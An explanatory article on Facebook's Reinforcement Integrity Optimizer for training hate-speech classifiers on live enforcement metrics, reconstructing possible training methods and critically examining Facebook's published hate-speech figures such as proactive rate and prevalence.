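# Facebook's Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer: training hate-speech classifiers on enforcement results

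## What Facebook announced and how its moderation system worked

Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) built the Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer (RIO) to train the machine-learning models that detect hate speech on Facebook and Instagram. These models are classifiers, which score how likely a post is to break a rule. Engineers usually train a classifier on a fixed collection of posts that people have already labelled, and judge it by how closely its output matches the labels. With RIO, Facebook wanted to train its classifiers on how well the live moderation system kept hate speech out of users' sight.

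Facebook announced RIO on 19 November 2020 in two posts on its AI blog. The more detailed post, *Training AI to detect hate speech in the real world* (2020), says that Facebook had deployed RIO at the end of the third quarter of 2020 and that it was already tuning the classifiers that automatically review everything people upload to Facebook and Instagram. Only the data sampler, which decides which examples a classifier trains on, was in place, and much of the design was still planned. The other post, *How AI is getting better at detecting hate speech* (2020), by chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer, surveys the company's detection tools. He calls the system the "Reinforced" rather than "Reinforcement" Integrity Optimizer, and both names are in use. Neither post contains a formula, an experiment or a measurement of what RIO alone achieved.

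### One post's path through the system

When someone uploads a photo with a caption that attacks a religious group, classifiers score the post as it arrives. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, the Facebook researchers Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) describe the usual arrangement at a large social network. There are hundreds of classifiers, one for each group of policies, and each gives the post a score between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of a violation.

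In a typical arrangement, as Facebook explained when it announced RIO, a second system uses the classifier's score to decide whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people), send it to a human reviewer, or leave it alone. The decision depends on thresholds, the scores above which the system acts. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer et al., 2020) describes the general pattern. A network may immediately delete posts that its classifier rates as violating with very high confidence, and it sends less certain cases to reviewers, sometimes demoting them while they await review. The paper's authors all worked at Facebook, but they caution that their survey does not describe the company's own procedures. Neither of Facebook's posts about RIO gives its thresholds for hate speech.

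Facebook can demote a post without first deciding that it violates policy. On a press call in February 2021, Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, explained that Facebook ranked each user's News Feed partly by how likely a post was to violate policy, along with signals such as users hiding or reporting it. A post judged moderately likely to violate policy could therefore reach fewer people even if it was never deleted. The transcript is titled *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), though the call covered the last quarter of 2020.

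Meanwhile, users may report the post. They reported millions of items a week, which reviewers handled in more than 50 languages, according to the product manager Kantor in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*. The reports are noisy because people also report fans of rival sports teams and spoilers for television shows. People in places with low digital literacy may not know that they can report anything, and a post can reach a large audience before anyone reports it.

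Reviewers cannot look at everything, so Facebook ranked cases by virality, severity of harm and likelihood of violation, according to Kantor, who did not give the weights. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) had earlier compared the queue to triage in an emergency room. If reviewers find a violation, Facebook removes the post, and its author can normally appeal. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that the pandemic reduced review capacity from the first quarter of 2020, and that the company could not always offer an appeal that year.

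### Scores, errors and rewards

An example with invented figures shows what a threshold does. A classifier scores 100,000 posts, 100 of which are hate speech, and flags every post that scores above the threshold.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 80 | 300 |
| Hate speech among them | 60 | 85 |
| False positives | 20 | 215 |
| Precision | 60/80 = 75% | 85/300 ≈ 28% |
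| Recall | 60/100 = 60% | 85/100 = 85% |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that get flagged. A false positive is a permitted post that the system wrongly flags or removes. Lowering the threshold catches 25 more hateful posts but also wrongly flags 195 more permitted ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how flagged posts are handled. Sending the extra flags to reviewers mostly takes up their time, but if the system deletes posts automatically, 195 more people lose posts that broke no rule. Halevy and colleagues therefore recommend leaning towards recall and leaving the final decision to people.

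Precision and recall also apply to the moderation system as a whole. In 2025, Meta began publishing an estimate of precision for all its enforcement. According to Meta's *Precision*, it makes this estimate by relabelling a sample of the content it acted on. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a figure of about 91% for Facebook at the end of the first half of 2026. Facebook does not publish the system-wide counterpart of recall, the removal rate, which is the share of all hate speech posted that is later removed.

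A classifier usually learns from labels. It scores each training post, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the answer a person gave. In reinforcement learning, a program has no answer to copy. It tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to receive more reward next time. A program learning chess might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. RIO's rewards were to be online metrics, which Facebook measures on the running platform, rather than offline metrics, which engineers compute on stored data. Any reward of this kind is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. For example, a company can count how many people saw a post as a proxy for the harm it does, which can't be measured directly.

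### What Facebook counted

Facebook reported on its moderation every quarter, and three of the measures it reported matter for RIO. One is content actioned, the number of pieces of content the company acted on for breaking its rules. Meta's *Content actioned* lists removal, warning screens and disabled accounts as examples of action, but not demotion. Removing a Facebook post with four photos adds five to the total, one for each photo and one for the post.

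The proactive rate is the share of the content Facebook acted on that it found before a user reported it. The rate therefore excludes hate speech that nobody caught. On the day it announced RIO, Facebook put the rate for hate speech at 94.7%. The definition has also changed. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), which covers the end of 2021, counts content that the company "found and flagged" before any report. The later wording, in Meta's *Proactive rate*, is "found and actioned". If a classifier flags a post on Monday, a user reports it on Tuesday and a reviewer deletes it on Wednesday, the post counts as proactive under the older wording but not under the newer one.

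Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook first published it for hate speech on the day it announced RIO, estimating 0.10% to 0.11% for July to September 2020, or 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views. Facebook counts views because a post does harm by being seen. It estimates prevalence from a sample of views, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one (Facebook, 2019).

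The estimate works much like an opinion survey. Facebook draws a sample of content views, human reviewers label what the viewer saw, and the company uses the share of violations in the sample to estimate the share among all views. Reviewers in different languages and regions label the hate-speech samples. According to Meta, by late 2021 at least two people labelled every item and a third settled disagreements. Meta also said the sampling covered the parts of its platforms that account for more than 90% of views, though not every language.

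Because violations are so rare, the samples have to be large. With plain random sampling, estimating a rate near 0.1% to within 0.005 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1.6 million labelled views. Stratified sampling, which divides the views into groups and samples each group at its own rate, can reduce that number, and Meta lists it among its methods. Torabi and colleagues use "prevalence" differently, to mean the share of items that violate a policy, regardless of how many people saw them.

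All these measures, and the training labels, depend on a person deciding that something is hate speech. According to Kantor, Facebook's definition in November 2020 was a direct attack on people on the basis of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included race, ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, and serious disease or disability. Context can change the decision, since a slur may be acceptable when members of the group it targets use it among themselves, or when someone repeats it to condemn it.

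Facebook also broadened its definition of hate speech in the last quarter of 2020, when it banned content that denies or distorts the Holocaust, as its head of content policy, Monika Bickert, recalled on the February 2021 call. A reviewer could have correctly labeled such a post as permitted that summer, but by winter a classifier trained on that label would have learned an outdated rule.

### Why Facebook changed its training

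A fixed dataset can go out of date when policies change, and Facebook's announcement discussed other causes at length. Hate speech differs between countries and even between groups, it changes with the news, and people disguise it with sarcasm, slang, deliberate misspellings and altered photos. Torabi and colleagues report that a network can obtain roughly a thousand new labels a day for each policy group, too few to train a reliable classifier, so engineers pool the labels from a trailing window of time. The resulting classifier lags behind events and may miss new trends.

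Rarity makes this worse, because for some policies only about one item in 100,000 is a violation. Even at the higher rate in the table above, a classifier that flags nothing is correct on about 99.9% of posts, so standard training methods that optimize overall accuracy tend to produce that useless classifier. Having few violating examples also makes overfitting more likely, where a model performs well on the posts it trained on but badly on new ones. Some of the billions of permitted posts are more useful for training than others, so a person or an automated system has to choose which ones to use.

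The complaint most specific to RIO was about how teams divided the work. Engineers tuned a classifier offline for precision and recall, then ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old, to measure its effect on the live platform. The classifier was not "enforcement-aware", in Facebook's phrase, because its builders worked only on prediction while other teams looked at how the whole system performed. A classifier could therefore be good at catching hate speech that hardly anyone would see and still miss the posts that spread.

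In the invented example, the classifier misses 40 hateful posts at the threshold of 0.9. This calculation assumes that the 100,000 posts get 10 million views in total, and it ignores any views of the hateful posts that the system caught. If each missed post gets 25 views, prevalence is 1,000 in 10 million, or 0.01%. If 39 of them get 25 views each and the last one gets 9,025, prevalence is 0.1%. Precision and recall are the same in both cases, but users see ten times as much hate speech in the second.

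Facebook's remedy was to tune the classifier directly on how well the system protected people from seeing hate speech. Work by Torabi and colleagues supports the argument about ageing and scarce data. The only evidence for the drawbacks of separating prediction from enforcement is Facebook's own description, which doesn't estimate how much hate speech got through as a result.

### RIO after the announcement

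Facebook discussed RIO again on 11 February 2021, when it published its figures for the last quarter of 2020. In *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection*, Schroepfer described it as a system that lets moderation tools learn constantly from each day's new posts. He named it alongside Linformer, a design that lets large language-understanding models run with less computing power. On the press call that day, he said the company had put RIO into production in November, which conflicts with the earlier date of the end of September. A gradual rollout would reconcile the two dates, but Facebook did not mention one. The discrepancy affects any comparison of the figures before and after the launch, because RIO ran for the whole fourth quarter if it launched at the end of September but for at most two months of it if it launched in November.

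Schroepfer also wrote that Facebook had published the research behind these systems and released the code. This is true of Linformer, but there appears to be no public paper, patent or engineering talk about RIO.

In August 2021 Schroepfer described RIO again, in nearly the same words as the original announcement, on the call recorded in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q2 2021* (2021). He expected it to keep reducing the prevalence of hate speech "long into the future", and added that reinforcement learning helps when good training data is scarce. He did not say whether the parts still planned in November 2020 had been deployed. Meta (2022) described the "Reinforced Integrity Optimizer" in one sentence, on a Transparency Center page dated 19 January, as a system that learns from online signals. That page's separate list of technology that Meta had opened to outside researchers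 includes Linformer but not RIO. By March 2026 the company was deploying what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls more advanced AI systems for enforcement. The report does not mention RIO, and it is unclear whether any part of RIO still runs.

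## How to train a classifier on enforcement results

This procedure is a reconstruction, because Facebook published no algorithm, reward formula or ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes) for RIO. The outline comes from Facebook's two posts, and the details come from published methods for the same tasks. Facebook has not said that it used any of those methods.

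### The training loop

Training a classifier on enforcement results takes six steps:

1. Choose a live metric, such as the number of views that hate speech receives.
2. Propose a candidate, meaning a selection of training data and a set of model settings.
3. Train a classifier to that specification.
4. Estimate how the metric would change if this classifier replaced the current one, either by simulating the moderation system or by running an A/B test.
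5. Feed the estimate back as a reward, so that later proposals resemble the ones that did well.
6. Repeat, and deploy the best candidate.

Facebook described four components, which fit the steps as shown below. VentureBeat reported the same status for each of them in November 2020.

| Component | Step | Job | Status in November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sampler | 2 | Estimates the value of training examples and picks which to use | Described as working |
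| Model optimizer | 2 | Lets engineers write the list of parameters and features to search | Still being deployed |
| Deep reinforced controller | 2 and 5 | Generates candidates: a way of sampling data, features, a network design and training settings | Still being deployed |
| Enforcement and ranking simulator | 4 | Supplies the online signals for each candidate | Still being deployed |

In this reconstruction, reinforcement learning happens outside the classifier. The classifier in step 3 can learn from human labels in the usual way, and the reward only influences which labels it is trained on and how engineers configure it. Other researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to the classifier itself. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models trained this way used scarce labels up to 10 to 100 times more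 efficiently than models given ordinary supervised training.

Three of the four components were unfinished in November 2020, including the simulator that was meant to provide the reward signal, so it is unclear what the data sampler was learning from. Facebook may have used A/B tests in the meantime, or engineers may have passed live measurements back by hand. Schroepfer also wrote in his post that RIO let Facebook focus training on violations its production models had missed, which a sampler could do with a fixed rule instead of reinforcement learning.

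### What a live metric rewards

Schroepfer told reporters that RIO used "some of the prevalence metrics and others" as its score and tried to lower them, according to Engadget's *Facebook hopes its new AI moderation tools can further counter hate speech*. An invented example shows how much such a metric can differ from recall. Of 100 hateful posts, 90 would get 100 views each and 10 would get 10,000 each, or 109,000 in total. Classifier A catches the 90, which account for 9,000 views, and classifier B catches the 10, which account for 100,000. Neither flags any permitted posts.

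| | Posts caught | Recall | Hateful views prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90 with small audiences | 90% | 9,000 (8%) |
| Classifier B | 10 with large audiences | 10% | 100,000 (92%) |

An engineer who tunes for recall would choose A, and one who tunes for prevalence would choose B.

The table makes the strong assumption that the system catches each post before anyone sees it. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, a 2023 case study of Facebook around the US Capitol riot, estimated that posts had reached more than three quarters of their potential engagement by the time Facebook removed them. If both classifiers in the example act after three quarters of the views have happened, A prevents only 2% of hateful views and B prevents 23%. B still prevents more hateful views than A unless it acts much later. If A acts instantly, B loses its advantage once it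 acts after 91% of the views of the widely seen posts have happened.

The same study supports Facebook's point about reach. Removing a viral post prevented 7,289 engagements on average, compared with 151 for other posts, even though Facebook took longer to remove the viral ones.

A classifier scores a new post before it has an audience, so a metric based on views needs a forecast. Meta has published one such metric for its review queue. As Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, explain, the "integrity value" of taking down a violating post is

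(predicted future views + constant) × severity.

The forecast is based on how views of similar posts by similar users grew over time. The constant ensures that severe violations still count when few people will see them, and its size can determine which classifier scores higher. In the example, where every post is equally severe, B scores higher if the constant is below about 1,138 views, and A scores higher if it is above that. Meta did not publish the constant.

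### How a sampler can learn the value of examples

Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019), in *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model alongside the classifier to estimate how useful each training example is. This second model does the job of RIO's data sampler, and each round of training works as follows:

1. The sampler looks at a batch of 2,000 labelled examples and gives each a probability of being useful.
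2. It keeps or drops each example at random according to that probability.
3. The classifier trains for 200 steps on the examples that remain.
4. The procedure measures the classifier's error, or loss, on a small validation set that resembles the data the classifier will face in use.
5. If the loss is lower than its recent average, the sampler becomes more likely to repeat the choices it just made. If the loss is higher, it becomes less likely to repeat them.

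The last step follows a standard reinforcement-learning rule called REINFORCE:

change in φ = β × (δ − L) × ∇ log π

Here φ stands for the sampler's internal parameters, β for the step size, L for this round's loss and δ for the moving average of recent losses. π is the probability the sampler gave to the selection it made, and ∇ log π is the direction to move φ to make that selection more likely. If the average loss is 0.50 and this round's is 0.45, the difference is positive, so the sampler raises the probabilities of the examples it kept and lowers those of the examples it dropped.

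All 2,000 examples share one reward, so a single round gives little information about any particular post. Over many rounds, the useful examples stand out because the classifier tends to do better when they are included. Yoon and colleagues say the method takes about twice as much computation as conventional training. They tested it on 12 public datasets, including two of spam messages. It beat the best existing methods by 14.6% when the training data came from a different source than the test data, and by 10.8% when the training data contained errors. Hate speech data has both problems, since old posts differ from new ones and reviewers make mistakes.

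To train on enforcement results, an engineer would replace the validation loss with a live metric. The rule allows this because it requires only a number at the end of each round. The engineer would not have to calculate how a small change in the classifier would alter that number, which would be very hard for a system with thresholds, review queues and a ranked News Feed. If the metric were hateful views prevented, the sampler would come to favour training posts that help the classifier catch widely seen hate speech.

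An engineer could get part of this benefit much more simply, without reinforcement learning, by weighting each training post by its views, so that missing a post with 10,000 views counts 100 times as much as missing one with 100. A learned sampler could still do better, because training on a post with few views may help the classifier catch a new slur that later spreads widely. An ablation comparing the two would show whether RIO's added complexity was worthwhile.

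### How a controller can search model designs

The deep reinforced controller was to choose the classifier's design as well as its data. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, had shown how a program could design networks for image recognition. Their controller is a small neural network that designs another network one choice at a time. For each layer, it chooses the number, height and width of the filters, which are small pattern detectors that scan the image. Each choice has four options, so there are 64 possible layers and about 69 billion possible six-layer networks. RIO's model optimizer would have let engineers write similar lists of options.

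Zoph and Le's system trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy on 5,000 images kept out of training, and used the cube of that accuracy as the reward. The controller learned by the same REINFORCE rule, again with a moving average as the baseline. Choices that led to above-average networks became more likely in later proposals.

The search tried 12,800 networks and found one with an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. That was slightly better than the previous best model of a similar design. The search took 800 graphics processors two weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field. The survey describes reinforcement learning as prominent in the early days of such searches, and notes that a later method made them faster by letting candidate networks share trained weights.

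### Estimating what a candidate would do

Zoph and Le could score a candidate as soon as it finished training by testing it on stored images. Measuring a live metric takes longer. If every candidate needed a two-week A/B test and Facebook ran 100 tests at a time, testing 12,800 candidates would take almost five years.

Each test would also need many human labels. With plain random sampling, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in hate-speech prevalence from 0.10% to 0.09%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1.5 million labelled views in each group. The engineers must also decide what to divide between the groups. If they divide viewers, deleting a post for one group deletes it for the other too, which hides the effect they are trying to measure. Facebook did not explain how it handled this problem, and the researcher Nathan Lambert complained about the omission in Interconnects'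 *Facebook Case Study*.

A simulator avoids much of the delay. It could score a month of stored posts with the candidate classifier, apply the thresholds and ranking rules, and add up the views that hate speech would have received. Engineers would then run live tests only on the few candidates that did best.

Meta followed this sequence for the review-queue system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe. The system uses a bandit algorithm, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that repeatedly chooses among options and receives results only for the options it chose. Many classifiers score each post, and every five minutes the algorithm adjusts how much each classifier's score counts, based on what reviewers find. Engineers chose the algorithm and its settings using a simulator that replayed the latest 30 days of data.

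They then ran an A/B test from 9 to 20 August 2021. Reviewers handled 1,184,526 items under the old ranking and 963,908 under the new one, and integrity value rose by 13%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the test is good evidence of an improvement but gives only a rough estimate of its size. The team dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through because of world events. Last month's data is likely to be a poor guide during such events, so dropping these markets may have made the system look somewhat better than it is.

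Another weakness of replaying old data is that reviewers mostly label posts that existing classifiers or users have flagged. The records therefore contain few labels for posts that everyone missed, which are the ones RIO was supposed to find. Avadhanula and colleagues address this through exploration: their algorithm gives a post extra priority when the relevant classifier's reliability is uncertain, and the reviewer's decision then provides some of the missing information. The random samples of views that Facebook labels to estimate prevalence could also help, since they include posts that nobody flagged.

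### Predictive Response Optimization

*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, February 2025) gives a much fuller account of a related Meta system, PRO. PRO fights scraping, the automated copying of user data from Facebook and Instagram. Existing classifiers flag accounts that seem to be automated, and PRO chooses a response to each one, such as disabling it, logging it out, asking it to solve a puzzle or leaving it alone. PRO does not train classifiers or deal with hate speech, but like RIO, it aims for measured results on the platform instead of accurate predictions.

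PRO's objective is to minimize total abuse while keeping each kind of cost within a budget:

minimize Σ abuse, subject to Σ cost_j ≤ B_j for every cost j

The sums run over all accounts, and B_j is the most of cost j that Meta will accept. Without these budgets, the best solution would be to block everyone. In the main trials, abuse was the number of scraping requests, weighted by how much identifiable information each one obtained. The costs were lost days of account activity and additional days on which users filed bug reports. PRO measures all of these relative to taking no action.

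Solving this problem for every account at once would take too long, so PRO gives each possible action a score:

score = change in abuse + w × change in cost

PRO picks the action with the lowest score, which is also the action with the highest reward. Suppose showing an account a puzzle would stop 40 spam posts and block 1 legitimate post, while disabling it would stop 50 and block 6. If w is 1, the scores are −39 and −44, so PRO disables the account. If w is 5, they are −35 and −20, so PRO shows the puzzle.

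A separate controller sets the weights. It takes a sample of the previous day's accounts, tries weights close to the current ones, and keeps the set predicted to allow the least abuse while staying within the budgets. This lets Meta make the system stricter or more lenient without retraining its models. Engineers added other costs in the same way, including one for text messages.

PRO also explores, using Thompson sampling. It predicts a range of possible results for each action, draws one result at random from each range and chooses the action with the best draw. An action with little data has a wide range, so PRO sometimes chooses it and collects more data on it. PRO retrains its models daily, mostly on recent data.

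This allowed PRO to respond when scrapers changed their behaviour. In spring 2023 it chose a new warning screen 13% of the time, but this fell to 4% about a month later, after some scrapers had learned to get past the screen. When a bug left users stuck in an identity check, PRO stopped using the check within two days.

Wilson and colleagues tested PRO against fixed rules written by engineers. They randomly divided accounts that a classifier had flagged at thresholds with at least 90% precision.

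| | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Period measured | 25 September to 8 October 2023 | 20 September to 3 October 2023 |
| Accounts under fixed rules | 546,289 | 495,083 |
| Accounts under PRO | 545,949 | 494,724 |
| Weighted scraping requests per account | 16,700 → 6,830 (−59%) | 3,540 → 3,380 (−4.5%) |
| Days active | +1.4% | −0.4% (not significant) |
| Days with a bug report | +12% (not significant) | −20% (not significant) |

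Wilson and colleagues give two reasons for the large difference between the platforms. First, Instagram's fixed rules only disabled accounts with high enough scores, while Facebook's also considered an account's age and history and could send its owner through a recovery process instead. Second, the team developed PRO for Instagram and spent less effort adapting it to Facebook. PRO also had nine actions to choose from on Instagram and only six on Facebook, which may have contributed. Much of the 59% figure is therefore due to a weak baseline, and a company that already has sophisticated rules should expect something closer to the Facebook result.

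The evidence that PRO did not harm ordinary users is weaker than the evidence that it reduced scraping. Most accounts in the trials were probably automated, so "days active" largely measured the activity of suspected scrapers. Bug reports were so rare that PRO could hardly predict them. On Instagram, its predictions had an error of 1.13, while always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

Wilson and colleagues call PRO "the first application of RL [reinforcement learning] to abuse reduction". More than four years earlier, Facebook had announced that RIO, a reinforcement-learning system, was already tuning its hate-speech classifiers. The PRO paper doesn't mention RIO in its text or its 84 references. PRO may well be the first published system to use reinforcement learning to choose among several penalties for abusive accounts, but the broader claim is hard to reconcile with Facebook's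 statements in 2020. Wilson and colleagues also overlook the review-queue system from 2022, which used a contextual bandit, the same type of reinforcement learning as PRO. Meta had deployed that system at scale and the paper still left it out, so the omission of RIO is little evidence that RIO had failed or been abandoned.

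## How to read Facebook's hate-speech figures

On the day it announced RIO, Facebook said that of the hate speech it removed in the third quarter of 2020, its AI had found 94.7% before anyone reported it. The rate had been 80.5% a year earlier and 24% in 2017. Facebook attributed the rise to better detection tools, such as XLM, a method for training one language model on many languages. It said RIO and Linformer, both recent additions, had improved detection further.

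The 94.7% rate for the third quarter of 2020 cannot show RIO's effect, because RIO went live at the end of that quarter at the earliest. VentureBeat reported at the time that the new figures did not reflect RIO's impact, and that the rate had also been 94.7% in the second quarter. The whole rise from 80.5% had therefore happened by the end of June, at least three months before RIO launched.

### The figures after the launch

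In the last quarter of 2020, the proactive rate reached 97%, and removals rose from 22.1 million to 26.9 million pieces of content. Prevalence fell to about 0.05% by the second quarter of 2021 and 0.03% in the third. On Meta's *Quarterly Integrity Update Press Call* (2022), Guy Rosen said it was 0.02% for the first quarter of 2022. The table compares the last quarter before RIO with the fourth quarter of 2021.

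| | July–September 2020 | October–December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.10–0.11% | 0.02–0.03% |
| Proactive rate | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Pieces of content acted on | 22.1 million | 17.4 million |

Prevalence fell by about three quarters, while the proactive rate barely moved and Facebook ended up acting on fewer pieces of content. RIO could produce this pattern by catching the few posts with very large audiences. But demoting hateful posts would have the same effect, and so would people posting less hate speech.

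Facebook changed several of these things at once. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, Rosen (2021) credited the decline to better technology and to News Feed ranking changes, including "improved personalization". He listed RIO as one of several technologies and described a new AI system that pooled what Facebook had learned about hate speech, bullying and incitement. Facebook had also begun warning some people that a post or comment they had typed might break the rules.

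Schroepfer had likewise credited the increase in removals in late 2020 to a "whole package of AI technologies", which had improved detection, especially in Spanish and Arabic. The ban on Holocaust denial took effect in the same quarter and gave Facebook more to remove. The amount of hate speech people post also varies. On the 2022 call, Monika Bickert said that violations often increase around major events, as they had in Ukraine and Russia after the invasion.

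These figures do not show how much of the decline, if any, is due to RIO. Measuring that would require comparing the same platform with and without RIO over the same period, and Facebook has published no such comparison.

### How the proactive rate can rise while removals fall

The proactive rate leaves out hate speech that nobody caught, so it can rise while the removal rate falls.

| | Found by the system | Removed after reports | Proactive rate | Removal rate |
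|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95 | 20 | 83% | 5.75% |
| Fewer removals after reports | 95 | 5 | 95% | 5% |
| Detection twice as good | 190 | 20 | 90% | 10.5% |

If Facebook removes fewer of the posts that users report, the proactive rate rises from 83% to 95%, even though more hate speech stays up. Doubling the amount of hate speech the system finds raises the rate only to 90%. A company judged by this rate would therefore gain more from neglecting user reports than from improving its classifier that much.

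Leaked documents indicate that something like this happened. Around 2019, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. The Journal reported that these changes made the company's AI look more successful in its public statistics than it was. The Journal does not say by how much, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 24% was due to better detection.

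Facebook's published figures show that removals following user reports fell from about 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2020 (5.3% of 22.1 million) to about 0.8 million in the fourth (3% of 26.9 million), the quarter after RIO's launch. If they had stayed at the earlier level, the proactive rate would have risen from 94.7% to about 95.7% instead of 97%, so much of the increase came from the fall in removals after reports. That fall may be benign, since a classifier that finds posts sooner leaves fewer for users to report, but reviewers acting on fewer reports would have the same effect.

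The number of posts that users flag as hate speech would help to distinguish between these explanations. The day after the RIO announcement, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hate, asked Facebook to disclose this number because the company often failed to remove flagged posts, according to *Facebook's latest efforts to combat hate speech aren't enough, ADL says* (Abril, 2020).

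Many journalists read the proactive rate as a removal rate. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* collects examples from 2020. Ars Technica wrote that algorithms caught about 95% of the hate speech on Facebook, and Fast Company wrote that Facebook was removing 95% of it before anyone saw it. Fast Company also made a second error, because a post that a million people saw still counts as proactive if none of them reported it first. Kissane also points to a 2021 Wired critique of the figure.

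### Internal estimates of the removal rate

Facebook employees' estimates of how much hate speech the company removed became public through Frances Haugen, a former product manager. In 2021 she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and gave documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the press. The two main estimates appear in different forms.

| | In the Journal's report | In the excerpts Kissane quotes |
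|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | Automated systems removed posts that generated 2% of the views of hate speech | Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech on the platform |
| March 2021 | Automated systems removed posts that generated 3–5% of the views | Facebook deleted less than 5% of all hate speech posted, and perhaps closer to 3% |

The sources disagree about whether the percentages refer to views or posts, and whether they cover only automated removals or everything Facebook removed. A third version, quoted from a 2021 study in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, is that Facebook "may action as little as 3-5% of hate", which could refer to either views or posts. The wording Kissane quotes for 2021 refers to hate speech "posted to Facebook", which suggests posts. However, the Journal's reporters reviewed the internal documents themselves and may have seen a definition that the excerpts leave out.

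Whether the estimate counts posts or views affects how to judge a system like RIO. If it counts posts, a removal rate of 5% could be compatible with preventing most views of hate speech, provided the 5% were the posts that would have spread furthest. If it counts views, that argument is weaker, but the estimate can understate what the system prevents. A post that Facebook deletes within a second gets almost no views, so a system that removed everything instantly would score close to zero unless the estimate included the views those posts would have gone on to receive.

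If 3–5% is the share of hate-speech posts that Facebook removed, then people posted about 540–900 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2020, when Facebook removed 26.9 million.

The 2021 estimate came several months after RIO's launch and was only slightly higher than the 2019 one. This is weak evidence about RIO because the methods may have differed, and the 2021 memo calls its own figure optimistic, adding that earlier, more rigorous versions had come closer to 3%. The 2021 estimate does show that Facebook was still far from removing most hate speech after RIO's launch. The 2019 note had said that without a major change in strategy, it would be very hard to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term.

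The memo with the 3–5% estimate also helps explain why the rate was so low. In another passage that Kissane quotes, it describes the company's "current approach" as paying people to label 100,000 pieces of content, training a classifier on them, and automatically deleting content at 95% precision. The author writes that this is "just never going to make much of a dent". Requiring such high precision means setting a high threshold for deletion, which lowers recall. The description is also surprising because RIO was supposed to replace training on a fixed set of labels, and Facebook had announced months earlier that RIO was in use. The author may have been simplifying, or RIO may have changed less of the training than the announcement implied.

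Kissane cautions that Haugen's disclosures consist of material that contradicts Facebook's public statements, and that the excerpts probably leave out dissenting views within the company. But several documents give similarly low figures. According to one, Facebook acted on 0.23% of the hate speech in Afghanistan.

The public and internal figures can both be correct. In Rochefort and Rogoff's *Cross-checking Facebook*, Ranking Digital Rights, a group that grades technology companies on their openness, called the two claims "not technically contradictory" but part of a long-standing strategy of obscuring and omitting information.

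### Rosen's reply

In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen rejected the charges that Facebook's technology was inadequate and that the company had misrepresented its progress. He argued that removals are the wrong thing to count because Facebook has several other ways to fight hate speech.

Facebook sets a high threshold for automatic deletion. Rosen wrote that a lower one would cause more mistakes on posts that look hateful but aren't, and harm people describing or condemning abuse they had received. For less certain cases, Facebook relies on demotion and human review. It may also stop recommending groups, pages and people that regularly post such material.

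Rosen said critics had also misunderstood the proactive rate. In 2016 Facebook relied mainly on user reports, and it introduced the rate to track its progress in finding violations itself. The rate had since risen from 23.6% to more than 97%, but Rosen acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that prevalence reflects what Facebook misses, because it counts the violating content that people see. Facebook used prevalence internally for the same reason. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%, and he attributed a "significant portion" of the drop to better and more widely used AI.

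Rosen is right that a low removal rate does not mean users see nearly all the hate speech that people post. If Facebook demotes a post that may be hate speech and halves its audience, it prevents half the views without removing it. But he gave neither a removal rate of his own nor the number of views that demotion prevented. Demotion also leaves the post available to anyone who looks for it, and according to the Journal, Facebook did not punish the accounts behind such posts.

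His view of the proactive rate also fits poorly with how the company used it. Schroepfer opened his February 2021 update with the 97% figure as evidence of how fast AI was improving. In its 2022 report on its controls, Meta still described the rate as "an indicator of how effectively we detected violations".

### What prevalence leaves out

Prevalence is a better guide than the proactive rate to how much hate speech reaches users, but it is an average over a very large number of views. The ADL estimated that the first published figure could amount to 10 billion views of hate speech a week, or 520 billion a year. At a prevalence of 0.10%, that implies about 10 trillion content views a week. If that total stayed the same, a prevalence of 0.02% would still mean about 2 billion views of hate speech a week. Facebook told Abril that prevalence describes overall levels and that people shouldn't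 use it to draw conclusions about the average user's experience.

That answer supports another of the ADL's objections, that prevalence does not show who sees the hate speech. Suppose 1,000 people each view 1,000 posts, and 1,000 of those million views are of hate speech. Prevalence is 0.1% whether everyone sees one hateful post or ten people see 100 each and the rest see none. The ADL argued that Facebook's algorithms could increase exposure for people who already look for such material. It also asked for data on how hate speech affects particular groups, including Muslims, Jews, Black people and LGBTQ+ people.

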